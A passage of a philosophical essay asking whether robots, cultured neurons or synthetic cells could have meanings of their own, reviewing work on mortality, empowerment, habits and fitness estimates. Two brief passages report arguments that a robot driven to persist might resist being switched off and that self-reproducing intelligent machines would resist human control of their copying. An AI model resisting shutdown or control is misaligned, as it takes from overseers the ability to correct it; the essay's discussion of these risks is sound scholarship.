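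Man and colleagues attribute the benefit to vulnerability. They say that a network which misidentifies a digit can mispredict the digit's effect on itself, so accurate classification becomes desirable to the network. But in their published pseudocode, when the network ingests an image, the change in its learning rate depends on the digit it assigned, not the correct label. A network that mistakes a 3 for an 8 predicts that its learning rate will rise, and it does. The classification only determines whether the network tries a higher or lower rate, which it then tests on recent data. Choosing the direction by coin toss could work just as well, so the advantage may come entirely from the testing. A network that chose by coin toss and then ran the same test would have been a useful comparison, but the random network in the experiment kept its changes without testing them.

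We could repair the design by letting the correct label determine the effect. If the network then mistakenly answered 3 and expected its learning rate to rise, the rate would fall, and the network would have been wrong about something that affected it. But the test in step 3 measures accuracy against labels that people supplied, so the goal of being accurate still comes from outside the network. The network also doesn't perish if it does badly, but only learns too fast or too slowly.

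### Robots that eat flies

Other engineers have made a robot's energy supply depend on living things. In a microbial fuel cell, bacteria digest food and pass electrons to an electrode. EcoBot-II, which a group in Bristol built in the mid-2000s, had eight such cells and ran for about 12 days on eight dead flies. The cells slowly charged capacitors, and each time these stored enough energy, the robot moved a short way towards a light and transmitted a temperature reading. A successor, EcoBot-III, could also take in food and expel waste.

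Animals get most of their usable energy from mitochondria, which descend from free-living bacteria, and that energy still counts as the animal's own. So EcoBot-II's reliance on bacteria to metabolise is not enough to distinguish it from an animal. A more important difference is that an animal uses much of its energy to rebuild its body, including the mitochondria. EcoBot-II used its electricity to move and transmit, and none of it to repair a wheel or a circuit. If the flies ran out, the bacteria would eventually die, but the rest of the robot would be as sound as before and would work again with fresh cells.

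### States with no return

*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, including Damasio, 2025) gives a more general account of what a robot could lose. It is mainly about how to build robots that cope with unfamiliar situations and look after people, but another aim is to build agents whose own condition matters to them without anyone having imposed that value on them.

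Christov-Moore and colleagues define an agent as a set of sensors, a policy that selects actions, and actuators that carry them out. Most simulated agents are partly outside their world, because nothing that happens there can damage their sensors or actuators. An embodied agent is part of its environment. The researchers call this condition being-in-the-world, a phrase from the philosopher Martin Heidegger, and pair it with being-towards-death.

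| Term | Definition |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity | The capacity of events in the world to change the agent's sensors, policy or actuators |
| Terminal state | A state that no action by the agent can lead out of |
| Mortality | The condition of an agent that has to contend with terminal states |
| Vulnerability | How far changes to the agent's sensors, policy or actuators make a terminal state more likely |
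| Irreversibility | A property of a change, proportional to the time and energy needed to undo it |

Smashing a glass jar is harder to reverse than taking off its lid. Entering a terminal state is infinitely irreversible by this definition, because from the agent's point of view no amount of time or energy will undo it.

Christov-Moore and colleagues' definition of death depends on what an agent can still do, which makes it a better candidate for grounding stakes than the heat a process gives off. A ten-kilogram robot that falls three metres down a well releases about 300 joules, as much as a candle does in four seconds, but the robot may never get out. However, the definition leaves the status of a robot with a flat battery unclear. Christov-Moore and colleagues first exclude states from which an external reset allows recovery, which suggests that a robot whose owner will recharge it has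 not died. They later say that outside help may restore parts of a system whose state is terminal from its own perspective, which suggests that the robot has died even though it can be recharged.

As defined, mortality is also too weak a condition for meaning. A thermostat meets the definition because it has a sensor, a policy and an actuator, and corrosion can permanently disable it. Christov-Moore and colleagues therefore add a drive to counteract the drift towards terminal states. They argue that the best long-term way to do this is to maximise empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's actions can influence its future. In the simplest case, a robot that can reliably reach any of four positions has log₂ 4, or 2, bits of empowerment. If a broken wheel leaves it only two positions, it has 1 bit, and in a terminal state it has none.

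The rest of their case rests on reasoning and other people's simulations, as they report no experiments of their own. They argue that an agent with a long future to protect will learn how its world works, avoid drastic actions it cannot undo, and help others whose cooperation keeps its options open. In one simulation, agents that sought to keep as many future paths open as possible headed straight for food when their energy was low and explored when it was not, without being rewarded for surviving. In a version with a pet, the agent gave up some of its freedom of action to let the pet move about.

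Christov-Moore and colleagues also cite a result that is less favourable to their case. When two simulated agents both had to regulate themselves to survive, seeing each other's condition did not make them helpful. They helped only when the researchers made each agent's drive depend partly on how badly the other was doing, so the concern for others came from the design. Nobody has yet shown that mortality makes a physical robot more adaptable or more caring. Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge that a robot motivated to persist might resist being switched off, though they think powerful agents with no stake in the world could be more dangerous.

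### Whose battery is it?

Suppose a designer programs a robot to return to its charger whenever its battery falls below 20 percent. The designer chose both the rule and the threshold, so the robot's concern for its battery seems no more its own than the hunger of Parisi's robot. But natural selection shaped animals' drives in a similar way. Rats feel hungry because their hungrier ancestors left more offspring, not because they chose to care about food.

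Enactivists can answer that natural selection has no purposes to pass on. This does distinguish a rat from the vending machine, whose owners could change what counted as a mistake by shipping it to Panama. It shows that the rat's goals don't come from anyone else's purposes, but not what makes them the rat's own. The answer also puts too much weight on where a goal came from. Breeders have shaped the desires of sheepdogs for centuries to serve their own purposes, and a sheepdog's wish to herd still seems to belong to the dog.

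A drive is different from a need. A rat with damage to a particular part of the hypothalamus may starve beside a full bowl, because it has lost the drive to eat but still needs food. Similarly, if someone deletes the 20 percent rule, the robot's battery will run down. The designer supplied the drive by writing that rule, but the robot needs electricity with or without it. So the objection that the designer wrote the rule does not by itself distinguish the robot from the rat.

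A starved rat's body breaks down, and nobody can restart it with food a month later, whereas a robot with a flat battery stays undamaged until someone plugs it in. Engineers could reduce this difference by storing everything the robot learns only in ordinary working memory, which loses its contents soon after the power goes off. Running flat would then permanently erase what the robot had learned, whatever its designer had written about batteries. Such a robot would have something to lose in a fairly literal sense, although it would not produce any of its own parts.

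As with the candle flame, the question is whether the loss would be a failure for the robot or just something that happened to it. The argument that organisms have norms because they must act to go on existing would apply to this robot too, unless its defenders add that an organism must also build itself. The argument would then depend on self-production as well as the risk of ceasing to exist.

Real stakes also would not settle what the robot's states are about. As a battery ages, it holds less charge, but its voltage when full may hardly change. Suppose a robot with an old battery measures the voltage, treats the battery as full, sets off across a field and runs out of power halfway. Whether its internal state was wrong depends on whether the state was supposed to indicate the voltage or how far the robot could travel. We might find the answer in the designer's manual, but the robot's need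 for power does not settle it, just as a bacterium's need for food did not settle whether its receptors were about galactose or survival.

### Habits that maintain themselves

Kiverstein and colleagues look for goals that are not chosen by a designer and do not depend on staying alive. They describe a habit as a pattern of perception and action that helps maintain itself. Drinking coffee every morning reinforces the brain pathways, movements and kitchen arrangement that make coffee likely the next morning. If the person stops for long enough, these supports weaken and the habit disappears. A habit can therefore be precarious in much the same way as a metabolism, even when it harms the body, as smoking does.

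They call this organisation sensorimotor autonomy. On their view, a robot that acquired such habits would have norms of its own, even without a metabolism, because situations would be good or bad for it depending on whether they helped sustain its way of acting. Di Paolo (2010), in *Robotics Inspired in the Organism*, likewise asks whether habits could form an identity beyond that of the organism, and explores this by extending his models of the robot with distorted vision.

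This proposal does better than a programmed battery rule on the test of ownership, because the designer would choose how habits form but the robot's history would determine which ones it had. It also explains how something can matter to a person without helping them survive, as a crossword can matter to someone who solves one every evening.

But some patterns that maintain themselves do not belong to any agent. People crossing a field follow a path because earlier walkers wore down the grass, and by following it they keep the grass down. If they stop, the path grows over, yet nothing is good or bad for the path. Kiverstein and colleagues can reply that the path does not regulate anything, whereas an agent with habits seeks out the conditions that sustain them. That reply is reasonable, but it relies heavily on adaptivity, not just self-maintenance. It also leaves open what to say when norms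 conflict. A cigarette sustains a smoker's habit and damages the smoker's lungs, and a smoker trying to quit would not accept the habit's standard as their own.

Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, use conflicts of this kind to explain error without appealing to natural selection. In their account, patterns of action depend on one another, and failure is a lack of coordination among them. They apply this idea to an experiment in which an infant repeatedly finds a toy at place A, watches someone hide it at place B, and reaches for A again. The infant's established way of reaching conflicts with its goal of getting the toy.

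The conflict between reaching to A and attending to B gives the infant a standard that doesn't come from an observer and that concerns a toy rather than survival. But the conflict alone doesn't show whether the reach or the attention is mistaken. If the toy had secretly moved back to A, the reach would succeed and the attention to B would be misplaced. The reach to A is an error because the infant is trying to get the toy and the toy is at B. If we define error as conflict, we still need to explain what makes the infant's goal about the toy.

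### An estimate of one's own reproduction

Van Hateren (2015), in *How the Symbol Grounding of Living Organisms Can Be Realized*, proposes that all meaning derives from reproduction. Every organism has an expected rate of reproduction at each moment, which he calls its true fitness, f_true. This rate depends on the organism and its surroundings. It falls when food is scarce and reaches zero at death. Van Hateren suggests that organisms also contain an estimate of this rate, f_est. He takes the estimate to be spread through the whole organism, so no single nerve cell or chemical has to carry it.

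The estimate controls how much the organism changes at random, within its lifetime and, through mutation, across generations. In his diagram, the random variation is roughly proportional to 1/f_est, so halving the estimate roughly doubles the variation. An organism has little reason to change when it is doing well, but when it is doing badly, staying the same probably leads to extinction and a random change might help. Many changes make matters worse, which lowers the estimate and produces still more variation. If a change helps, the estimate rises, the variation falls and the organism stays close to its new way of living. The simulated cell that kept swimming while starved and slowed down when fed found food in a similar way. Most variants fail, but the few that succeed can multiply exponentially, so the variation is worthwhile on average. Van Hateren reports that the mechanism works in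 evolutionary simulations.

He argues that the estimate f_est is about true fitness, f_true. The connection is loose, because the organism constructs the estimate in its own way and could have done so differently. But organisms whose estimates had nothing to do with their real prospects would have lost out to others. The parts of the estimate inherit this aboutness. If predators lower an animal's true fitness, and some internal factor lowers its estimate when predators are near, that factor is about predators.

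An estimate can be wrong in several ways:

- It can omit something that affects reproduction, such as a new disease.
- It can include the right factor but measure it badly or give it the wrong weight.
- It can include a factor that has no effect on reproduction. An animal might treat a harmless smell as a danger, and the factor would then refer to a danger that does not exist.

Van Hateren uses the last case to explain how people can think about unicorns. More complex symbols arise when an organism combines simple factors into one, such as "danger". Animals that cooperate benefit from using roughly the same combinations, so communication makes the symbols more alike and more stable.

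This account explains error better than a battery rule does, because the estimate can differ from what it estimates. It does less well at explaining what a mistaken factor is about. If a factor corresponds to nothing in the animal's true fitness, the theory gives no clear reason to say it refers to a unicorn rather than a dragon.

Mules pose another problem because they are almost always sterile. A mule's true rate of reproduction is practically zero whether or not it finds grass, yet its perception of grass seems as much about grass as a horse's. Van Hateren could say that the mule inherited its way of estimating fitness from fertile ancestors, for whom grass did matter. The content would then come from past selection, as teleosemantics holds, and the mule's own chances of reproducing would contribute little. His simulations cannot settle this, because they test whether the mechanism is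 useful, not whether it produces content.

The theory does not require carbon or a metabolism like ours, so in principle engineers could build machines to which it applies. Van Hateren thinks they should not. The machines would have to gather their own materials and energy, copy themselves with variations, and evolve without a fixed limit. At times their numbers would grow exponentially, which he calls a plague, and they would compete with people and other living things for resources. Their ultimate goal would be their own reproduction, and he sees no reason to expect it to agree with ours.

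Van Hateren also doubts that a safer goal could replace reproduction. Suppose engineers built robots that estimated how fast they could move, and varied more when the estimate was low. Speed would have little to do with how well autonomous robots reproduced, so the estimate would not be about their fitness, and its parts would get no aboutness from it. If the robots could change their own goals, those whose goals drifted towards reproduction would gradually take over. He expects this to happen sooner in intelligent robots, because intelligence requires an agent to keep revising its subordinate goals.

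People could instead control the copying, as farmers control the breeding of cattle. Van Hateren mentions this possibility in a note and objects that agents intelligent enough to reason with symbols would resist it, and that enforcing it would probably be unethical. Neither objection shows that the agents' symbols would be meaningless. If engineers copied only the fastest robots, speed would determine a robot's true rate of reproduction, and a robot that estimated its chances of being copied could have the kind of estimate he describes. His theory would then seem to imply that a robot can have original content even if its designers chose what it had to be good at, as long as it has its own estimate of how well it is doing.

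## Living neurons in a dish and cells built from parts

EcoBot-II used living bacteria only as a power supply, but other engineers have let living nerve cells steer a robot. A nerve cell has a metabolism, rebuilds its own membrane and dies without care, so such a robot contains some of the self-production that other robots lack. If living material were enough for meaning, the robot's signals should mean something to it.

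### A robot steered by rat neurons

In *Controlling a Mobile Robot with a Biological Brain*, Warwick, Xydas and colleagues (2010) describe a robot they built at the University of Reading. They took tissue from the brains of rat embryos, separated the cells with enzymes and placed about 100,000 neurons on a glass plate fitted with electrodes. Within an hour the neurons began to connect, and after a week they were producing electrical signals.

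The robot was a small wheeled machine that exchanged signals with the dish by radio. When its sonar detected a wall about 30 centimetres ahead, a computer sent a pulse to one electrode. If a second electrode then picked up activity, the computer told the robot to turn. The team had searched for a pair of electrodes where neurons near the second responded to pulses at the first more than 60 percent of the time, but rarely to pulses anywhere else. Because the team used an existing connection as a switch, the culture did not have to learn to avoid walls.

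The culture worked rather poorly as a switch. Over more than 100 trials, only 46 percent of the robot's turns were responses to a wall. The rest happened when neurons fired without a pulse. When a simple electronic circuit replaced the culture, the figure was 95 percent. Warwick and colleagues suggest that some of the spontaneous turns might have been responses to "some thought in the culture", though they also compare the background activity to epilepsy. The robot seemed to get better at avoiding walls with practice, but the researchers had not yet confirmed this.

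The team kept the neurons in an incubator at 37 °C and replaced half of their liquid twice a week, and most cultures stayed highly active for about three months. Whether the robot crashed or turned in time had no effect on the neurons' care or how long they stayed active. The builders could have made the same signal mean "speed up" instead of "turn" without changing how the neurons responded to the pulse. The signal's content came from the wiring outside the dish, much as the vending machine's came from its owners.

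### Training a culture to play Pong

Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022), in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, connected cultured neurons to a simulation of the video game Pong, in which the player moves a paddle to hit a ball back. Some of the neurons came from mouse embryos and others from human stem cells. Eight electrodes stimulated the culture in a pattern that depended on the ball's position. Activity in one region of the culture moved the paddle up, and activity in another moved it down.

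The team, led by the Melbourne company Cortical Labs, could not reward the neurons with food or praise, so it took its feedback rule from the free-energy principle, which implies that a system will act to make its input less surprising. After a hit, all the electrodes fired together at 100 pulses a second for a tenth of a second. After a miss, the culture received unpredictable pulses for four seconds, and then the ball set off again in a random direction. If the principle is right, the neurons should come to avoid whatever leads to the unpredictable pulses.

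Kagan and colleagues compared the first five minutes of each 20-minute session with the remaining 15.

| What controlled the paddle | Sessions | Did rallies get longer? |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse neurons | 101 | Yes |
| Human neurons | 138 | Yes |
| Neurons that received no signals about the ball | 42 | No |
| A dish of liquid without cells | 80 | No |
| Random noise in a computer | 38 | No |

At first the human neurons did worse than the dish without cells, but they finished slightly ahead of the mouse neurons. Neither kind reliably kept what it had learned from one day to the next.

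A second experiment, with 486 sessions, varied the feedback. Cultures that received the usual pulses improved. When a miss led only to silence and a restart, the cultures did not improve significantly during a session, but they ended up playing better than cultures that received no feedback, for which the ball kept bouncing after a miss. So information about the ball was not enough for the cultures to learn.

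This is good evidence that the feedback changed how the neurons behaved, but weaker evidence for the free-energy principle. The team used the entropy of the neurons' activity as a rough measure of surprise. Silence after a miss raised this entropy more than the unpredictable pulses did, yet cultures given silence learned less. Kagan and colleagues call their results supportive but not conclusive. They also suggest that regular pulses might stabilise the connections between neurons and irregular pulses disrupt them. A culture might then work rather like Ashby's homeostat, which became stable by trial and error, without needing to predict anything.

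The Pong culture has a slightly better claim than the rat-neuron robot to a standard of its own, because the training depends on how neurons respond to disorder. But hitting the ball is not part of that standard. Under the same theory, the culture would have learned to miss if the researchers had sent the unpredictable pulses after hits. Kagan and colleagues describe the culture's goal as "externally defined".

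### Was the culture sentient?

Most people would call a creature sentient if it can feel. Kagan and colleagues instead call a system sentient if it is "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. Their cultures seem to meet that definition, but so does Di Paolo's simulated robot, which learned to find lights again after he swapped its sensors, and few people would call that robot sentient.

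Thirty researchers wrote to the journal to discuss why the paper had provoked a "widespread negative reaction from the scientific community" (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023, *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish*). We cannot tell from the length of a rally whether a culture feels anything, and a word that suggests it does was bound to mislead. The same caution applies to meaning, because a culture could adapt to its input without any of its states being about a ball.

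Later work has mostly concerned performance and equipment. *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* (2025) compared the Pong cultures with deep reinforcement learning programs, in which an artificial neural network learns from rewards. The cultures improved more than the programs when both had the same amount of play. This result concerns how much practice a system needs, and a system can learn quickly without its states having any content of their own.

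The cells also need constant care. New Atlas reports that Cortical Labs feeds them, controls their temperature and keeps them alive for up to 12 months. In 2025 the company launched a self-contained version, the CL1, in which pumps and a temperature control do much of this work. The machine as a whole still doesn't maintain itself, because the neurons do nothing to build, repair or power the pumps that keep them alive.

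### The zombie mouse

Nasuto helped build the Reading robot, but in *Of (zombie) mice and animats* he and Bishop deny that such a robot could understand anything. One of their reasons is that the culture has no real body. They follow Diego Cosmelli and Evan Thompson, who hold that a body must regulate its own internal processes as well as sense and act on the world. The robot senses with sonar and moves on wheels, but the incubator regulates the culture's internal conditions. In a living rat, hunger affects the brain, and the brain's activity leads the rat to food, whereas nothing the cultured neurons do affects whether someone changes the liquid that feeds them.

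Nasuto and Bishop also argue that a complete living body would not produce understanding if someone else imposed its behaviour. They describe an experiment in which researchers made neurons in a mouse's brain sensitive to light. When the researchers lit up the right motor cortex, the mouse kept turning left, and when they switched the light off, it went back to exploring. Nasuto and Bishop imagine controlling a mouse so precisely that it answers questions about a Chinese story by pressing levers. This "zombie mouse" would be as alive as any other, but it would not understand the story, because its movements would not arise from any of its needs.

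This argument is convincing about the mouse, and it shows that a metabolism is not enough to give meaning to everything an organism does. It applies less clearly to training. A dog can learn to fetch a newspaper for its owner's purposes and still know what it is fetching. Nasuto and Bishop accept something similar for rats that learn to follow signals for a reward, since a rat might fit the task into its own understanding. They would say that a culture has no desires or understanding to build on. That may be true, but the fact that somebody trained the culture doesn't show that it lacked these at the start.

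### Weak and strong embodiment

In *Zombie mouse in a Chinese room*, Nasuto, Bishop and colleagues connect their argument to a distinction between weak and strong embodiment, which they credit to Tom Ziemke. Bishop and Nasuto (2026) define the two terms in *From Maps to Metabolism*. In weak embodiment, an engineer makes and organises the materials, sensors and motors, and connects them to a controller. In strong embodiment, the system's own activity produces and sustains its materials, physical structure and control processes. A rat is strongly embodied. A robot with a camera is weakly embodied, and so is the rat-neuron robot, although its controller is alive.

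The 2026 paper is mainly about consciousness and defends Alexander Lerchner's argument that computation alone cannot produce it. One possible reply to Lerchner is that computation in the brain is a physical process carried out by particular mechanisms, so a machine with the right mechanisms might be conscious. Bishop and Nasuto answer that the Reading robot had living, active neurons yet showed no sign of agency or understanding. They conclude that it had the right kind of tissue but lacked an organisation in which the whole system maintains itself.

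The experiment can't support such a specific conclusion, because the robot also lacked many other things. It had 100,000 neurons, while a mouse's brain has about 70 million. A fruit fly can find food, court a mate and learn from experience with about 140,000, so size is not the whole explanation. But the fly's neurons develop in an elaborate arrangement, and the Reading team had destroyed whatever arrangement the rat neurons once had. The culture also received only crude pulses from a single kind of sensor. Any of these differences could explain why it showed no understanding, even if metabolism had nothing to do with it.

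A fairer test would change only the connection between behaviour and survival. Engineers could give two similar cultures the same task, but supply fresh liquid to one only when it steered its robot to a feeding point. If that culture came to behave more flexibly, the link to survival would probably be responsible. We would still have to ask whether its signals were about the feeding point, the liquid or the pulses from the sensor.

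Who provides the food also cannot matter very much, since a hospital patient who depends on nurses and a feeding tube still has a mind. Bishop and Nasuto can reply that the patient's body still digests the food, repairs its tissues and regulates the brain, just as bacteria in a pumped supply of broth still build their own enzymes. That is a good reply, but it means that the reason the culture lacks meaning has to be that the neurons and the robot do not form a single system whose parts sustain one another, rather than that technicians care for it.

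Each neuron, however, does sustain itself much as a bacterium does. Anyone who thinks that a bacterium makes sense of its surroundings should probably say the same of every neuron in the dish. The sugar in the liquid would then matter to each of the thousands of cells in the culture, but the wall would not matter to any of them.

Strong embodiment also looks too strict if every part has to meet it. Nasuto and colleagues describe an experiment in which an electronic implant did the work of a rat's hippocampus, a part of the brain that is important for memory. The rat could do a task that required remembering places when the implant was on, but failed when it was off. The memory still seems to belong to the rat, even though the rat did not make the implant. Nasuto and Bishop set such cases aside because the animal is in charge of the whole system. If so, manufactured parts can help carry meaning,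 and what matters is how the whole is organised.

### Building a cell from parts

A synthetic cell would maintain itself despite being made of lifeless molecules, unlike the rat-neuron robot, which has living parts but does not maintain itself as a whole.

Bishop and Nasuto seem to doubt that anyone could assemble such a thing gradually. They rely on the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who held that an organism, unlike a machine, produces all of its own parts. They cite a proof by his student Aloisius Louie that a system has this closure either completely or not at all, and infer that nobody can achieve it by adding mechanical parts. But a system can gain an all-or-nothing property when its last part is added. Masons build an arch one stone at a time, though it cannot stand until the final stone is in place. Similarly, a membrane, ribosomes and enzymes that produce one another form a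 closed set only when all three are present, but that does not prevent a chemist from putting them together.

To be autopoietic, a synthetic cell would have to make its own membrane, enzymes and ribosomes and obtain the energy to do so. To reproduce, it would also have to copy its genes. Stano and Damiano (2023) add in *Synthetic cell research* that to be cognitive, the cell would also have to detect changes in its surroundings and adjust to at least some of them without losing its organisation.

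Laboratories have achieved parts of this. In 2016, researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute used chemically synthesised DNA to make a bacterium with only 473 genes. It feeds, grows and divides, but they had to put the DNA into an existing bacterium, which supplied the first membrane, enzymes and ribosomes. Other researchers start with separate molecules. They can enclose DNA, ribosomes and purified enzymes in a tiny bubble of fat, and the mixture makes proteins for some hours. Researchers have also made bubbles that copy DNA or produce some of their own membrane molecules. These bubbles still depend on the experimenter for ribosomes and most of their enzymes, and do not replace these parts as they wear out. In 2023, Stano and Damiano still described autopoietic synthetic cells as hypothetical.

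Some researchers have proposed a version of the Turing test in which a synthetic cell passes if living cells, such as bacteria, respond to its chemical signals as they would to those of another cell. Stano and Damiano object that this tests only imitation. A bubble that released the right signals might pass without making any of its own parts, just as a program might hold a conversation without understanding it.

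### Whose meanings would they be?

Stano and Damiano ask where a cell's meanings would come from if somebody built one that sustains itself. In a natural cell, an outside event may switch on one gene and not another because that response helps the cell maintain itself. They call the response the event's operational meaning for the cell, and trace it to the history of the cell and its ancestors in their environment. In a designed cell, the experimenter would have chosen the response in advance by designing both the cell's chemistry and its surroundings.

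Their answer is to build cells whose chemistry is flexible enough to reorganise itself, so that a cell might develop responses nobody had planned. They expect less from the complex biological molecules that many laboratories use, because these behave too predictably. A flexible cell would have a better claim to its own meanings, though its designer would still have chosen what could change and how easily.

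But it isn't obvious that a self-sustaining cell needs a history of its own. If chemists assembled an exact copy of *E. coli*, it would need sugar from its first moment, just like the copy that forms by accident in a pond. An enactivist who says that the accidental copy makes sense of its surroundings has no good reason to deny that the laboratory copy does too. Stano and Damiano's emphasis on history is closer to teleosemantics, according to which neither copy's receptors would have content at first. The chemists' intentions might give the laboratory copy's receptors a function, but many would call the resulting content derived.

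A successful synthetic cell would show that something people made can produce itself, so defenders of the self-production proposal could not dismiss a system merely because it is artificial. It would tell us very little about robots or computers that do not make their own parts. Because the cell would produce itself, it could not show that meaning is possible without self-production. It also could not show that self-production is enough for meaning, because we would still have to decide whether the cell's receptors were about sugar, food or survival, as we do for a natural bacterium.

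It would, however, let us separate the designer's standard from a need the cell has regardless of what its designer wants. Suppose a laboratory builds a self-sustaining cell to glow when its receptor detects a pollutant, and the cell can also feed on the pollutant and swims towards it. If a harmless but equally nourishing molecule triggers the receptor, the glow is a false alarm by the laboratory's standard, even though the molecule meets the cell's need for food.

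## A person thinking about a prime number: content that survival does not explain

A person who thinks that 7 is prime clearly has a thought with content, whereas we can doubt whether a synthetic cell or a dish of neurons has any content. The thought is about 7, and it is true because only 1 and 7 divide 7 exactly. A person who thinks that 91 is prime is mistaken, because 91 is 7 times 13. A physical account of human meaning should explain why the first thought is about 7 and why the second is false.

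Survival does little to explain why the thought that 7 is prime differs in content from the thought that 11 is prime. Both thoughts do equally little to keep anyone alive, and they take about the same energy. Checking 11 is slightly more work, because it takes two divisions, by 2 and 3, while checking 7 takes only the division by 2. But 13 takes the same two divisions as 11, and someone who remembers that all three are prime does no dividing.

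An animal's survival can also depend on prime numbers that it never thinks about. Some North American cicadas emerge every 13 or 17 years, and one hypothesis is that these cycles protect them by rarely coinciding with those of predators. If so, the cicadas benefit from 13 and 17 being prime without having any thoughts about it.

Usefulness is too coarse to determine content, even if a defender of the stakes proposal appeals, as with the mistaken belief about Sydney, to the usefulness of the general ability, here arithmetic. The philosopher Saul Kripke invented a rule called "quus", which gives the same answer as "plus" when both numbers are below 57, and otherwise gives 5. If our ancestors never needed to add numbers as large as 57, brains that followed quus would have kept them alive just as well as brains that added.

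### The energy cost of thinking

The human brain makes up about 2 percent of the body's weight and uses 20 percent of its energy at rest. In *The metabolic costs of cognition*, Jamadar, Behler and colleagues (2025) estimate that the brain uses about 17 watts and that goal-directed thinking adds only about 5 percent, or less than a watt. At that rate, an hour of hard thought takes about 3,000 extra joules, roughly a fifth of the energy in a grape.

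Most of the brain's energy goes to maintaining its cells and to activity that continues whether or not the person has a task. In grey matter, which contains the cell bodies of neurons and most of the connections between them, signalling uses about 70 percent of the energy and maintenance uses the rest. In white matter, the brain's long-distance wiring, maintenance uses 82 percent.

*Brains Are Expensive, but Cognition Is Often Cheap* (2025) also reviews measurements of whole-body energy use. A 5 percent increase in the brain's energy use raises the body's by only about 1 percent. Reading in a chair takes little or no more energy than sitting in it, and professional chess players in a laboratory did not use significantly more energy during a match than at rest. Solving differential equations feels much harder than watching reality television, but it probably burns a similar number of calories.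 Otto et al. (2026) report that neuroscientists still have no agreed explanation of why mental effort feels taxing.

The 5 percent figure is uncertain. Blazey, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Task-evoked deactivations*, scanned 22 people aged 65 to 78 on three days. On one day the participants rested, on another they pressed a button whenever a rotating checkerboard appeared, and on the third they silently completed words, such as HOUSE from HOU. The brain's total glucose use was on average 2.6 percent higher than at rest during the checkerboard task (plausible range −7.8 to +13.6 percent) and 8.0 percent higher during the word task (−2.8 to +19.3 percent), so neither task clearly changed it. Blazey and colleagues suggest that any real increase might come from greater alertness.

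These methods are too crude to show whether someone completed HOU as HOUSE or HOUR. The two thoughts must differ in the brain, and a finer instrument might even detect a difference in how much energy they use. But even if thinking of 11 took a billionth of a joule more than thinking of 7, that difference would not make it a thought about 11.

Unpredictability is another physical quantity that might accompany meaning. Froese, Karelin and Ikegami, in *Making meaning matter with irruption theory*, argue that if meaning affects what organisms do, its presence must in principle make a measurable difference. They suggest that when an agent acts on the meaning of a situation, its bodily processes become harder to predict, though they describe this idea as speculative. If they are right, a measurement could show that meaning was having an effect, but not what the meaning was, since thinking about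 7 could make the body just as unpredictable as thinking about 11.

### A hunger striker

In 1981 Bobby Sands, an IRA prisoner in Northern Ireland, refused food for 66 days and died. He and the prisoners who joined him wanted, among other things, the right to wear their own clothes. His beliefs about that demand and about how the British government might respond guided what he did each day, even though it was killing him.

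If someone had scrambled those beliefs, Sands would probably have lived longer. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure therefore gives the information in them a negative viability value, which they treat as misrepresentation. Yet Sands could have been right about the government, the uniform and his own approaching death. The case counts against any account on which a state's content, or its correctness, depends on how much that state helps its owner survive.

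The example of a hunger strike does not count against the claim that only something that can die can mean anything, since a hunger strike puts pressure on a government only because the striker can starve. It also does not count against teleosemantics, which explains content by what a mechanism did for the striker's ancestors. The ability to form beliefs may have helped those ancestors greatly.

### A patient on life support

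Suppose a woman is paralysed from the neck down. A ventilator keeps her breathing, a tube feeds her, and she passes the time by looking for primes. If she wrongly decides that 91 is prime, nothing happens to her. Hardly anything else she thinks or does affects whether the machines keep working.

This case counts against the version of the stakes proposal that requires a system to secure its own survival by acting well, as a bacterium does when it finds sugar or a robot does when it finds its charger. She has a lot to lose, but she could hardly lose it through her own mistakes. The case does not count against the requirements of metabolism and precariousness, because her body still rebuilds itself and its parts still need one another.

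A defender of the view that meaning depends on metabolism has to say where the metabolism must occur. If it is enough for brain cells to metabolise, the rat neurons that steered the Reading robot meet the requirement. If the whole body must maintain itself, a patient meets the requirement less and less as machines take over from her lungs, gut and kidneys, yet her thoughts about primes are still just as much about primes. A defender can say that the rest of her body still does enough, but then has to explain how much is enough, and why.

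### A patient under anaesthetic

A person under deep anaesthesia still metabolises but does not think about 7 or anything else. In brain scans in the 1990s, Michael Alkire and colleagues found that the anaesthetic propofol roughly halved the brain's glucose use. Half of the brain's usual 17 watts is still about ten times what hard thinking adds. The body also keeps repairing itself and can still die. So energy use, self-production and having something to lose are not sufficient for thinking, even when a human brain has all of them.

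Anaesthesia does not show that any of these is unnecessary. It also does not refute an enactivist who claims only that metabolism is sufficient for a simpler kind of sense-making, which might continue in the patient's cells.

For some operations on the aorta, surgeons cool a patient to about 20 °C and stop the circulation for up to half an hour. The brain's electrical activity ceases and its metabolism falls to a small fraction of normal, but patients usually wake with their memories. During the operation, the patient still believes that 7 is prime in the sense that a sleeping person still has beliefs. Stored beliefs can therefore survive a brief near-halt in metabolism, although a longer one would destroy the cells that store them.

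### From the cell to the human

Enactivists have long recognised that studying bacteria does little to explain how people do arithmetic. Froese (2011), in *Breathing new life into cognitive science*, calls the distance between a simple organism's way of living and human abstract thought the "cognitive gap". He considers it a gap in complexity that research can gradually close, because evolution and individual development have both already led from single cells to people capable of abstract thought.

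Froese proposes that social interaction links survival to abstract thought. He points out that children who grow up without human company do not develop the usual human abilities, while apes raised by people can absorb some human culture. He and Di Paolo have also argued that people need one another to see things as separate from their immediate concerns. For example, a hungry child alone with seven berries has reason to care about eating them, but two children counting them together need an answer that doesn't depend on who is hungrier.

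The theory behind this is participatory sense-making, which Hanne De Jaegher and Di Paolo introduced in 2007. When two people meet in a narrow corridor, they sometimes keep stepping to the same side. Each one's movement prompts the other's, and the interaction continues even though both want to get past. De Jaegher and Di Paolo conclude that an interaction can have an organisation of its own, which affects how the people in it make sense of things. In *The Enactive Approach*, Froese and Di Paolo (2011) refined the definition of social interaction to require that the participants regulate it jointly.

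In a 2009 experiment, Malika Auvray, Charles Lenay and John Stewart tested whether people interacting can accomplish something that they cannot do separately. Two blindfolded people each moved a cursor along the same virtual line and felt a touch on the finger whenever their cursor met the other person's cursor, a fixed object, or a "shadow" that copied the other cursor's movements at a constant distance. They had to click when they thought they had met the other person.

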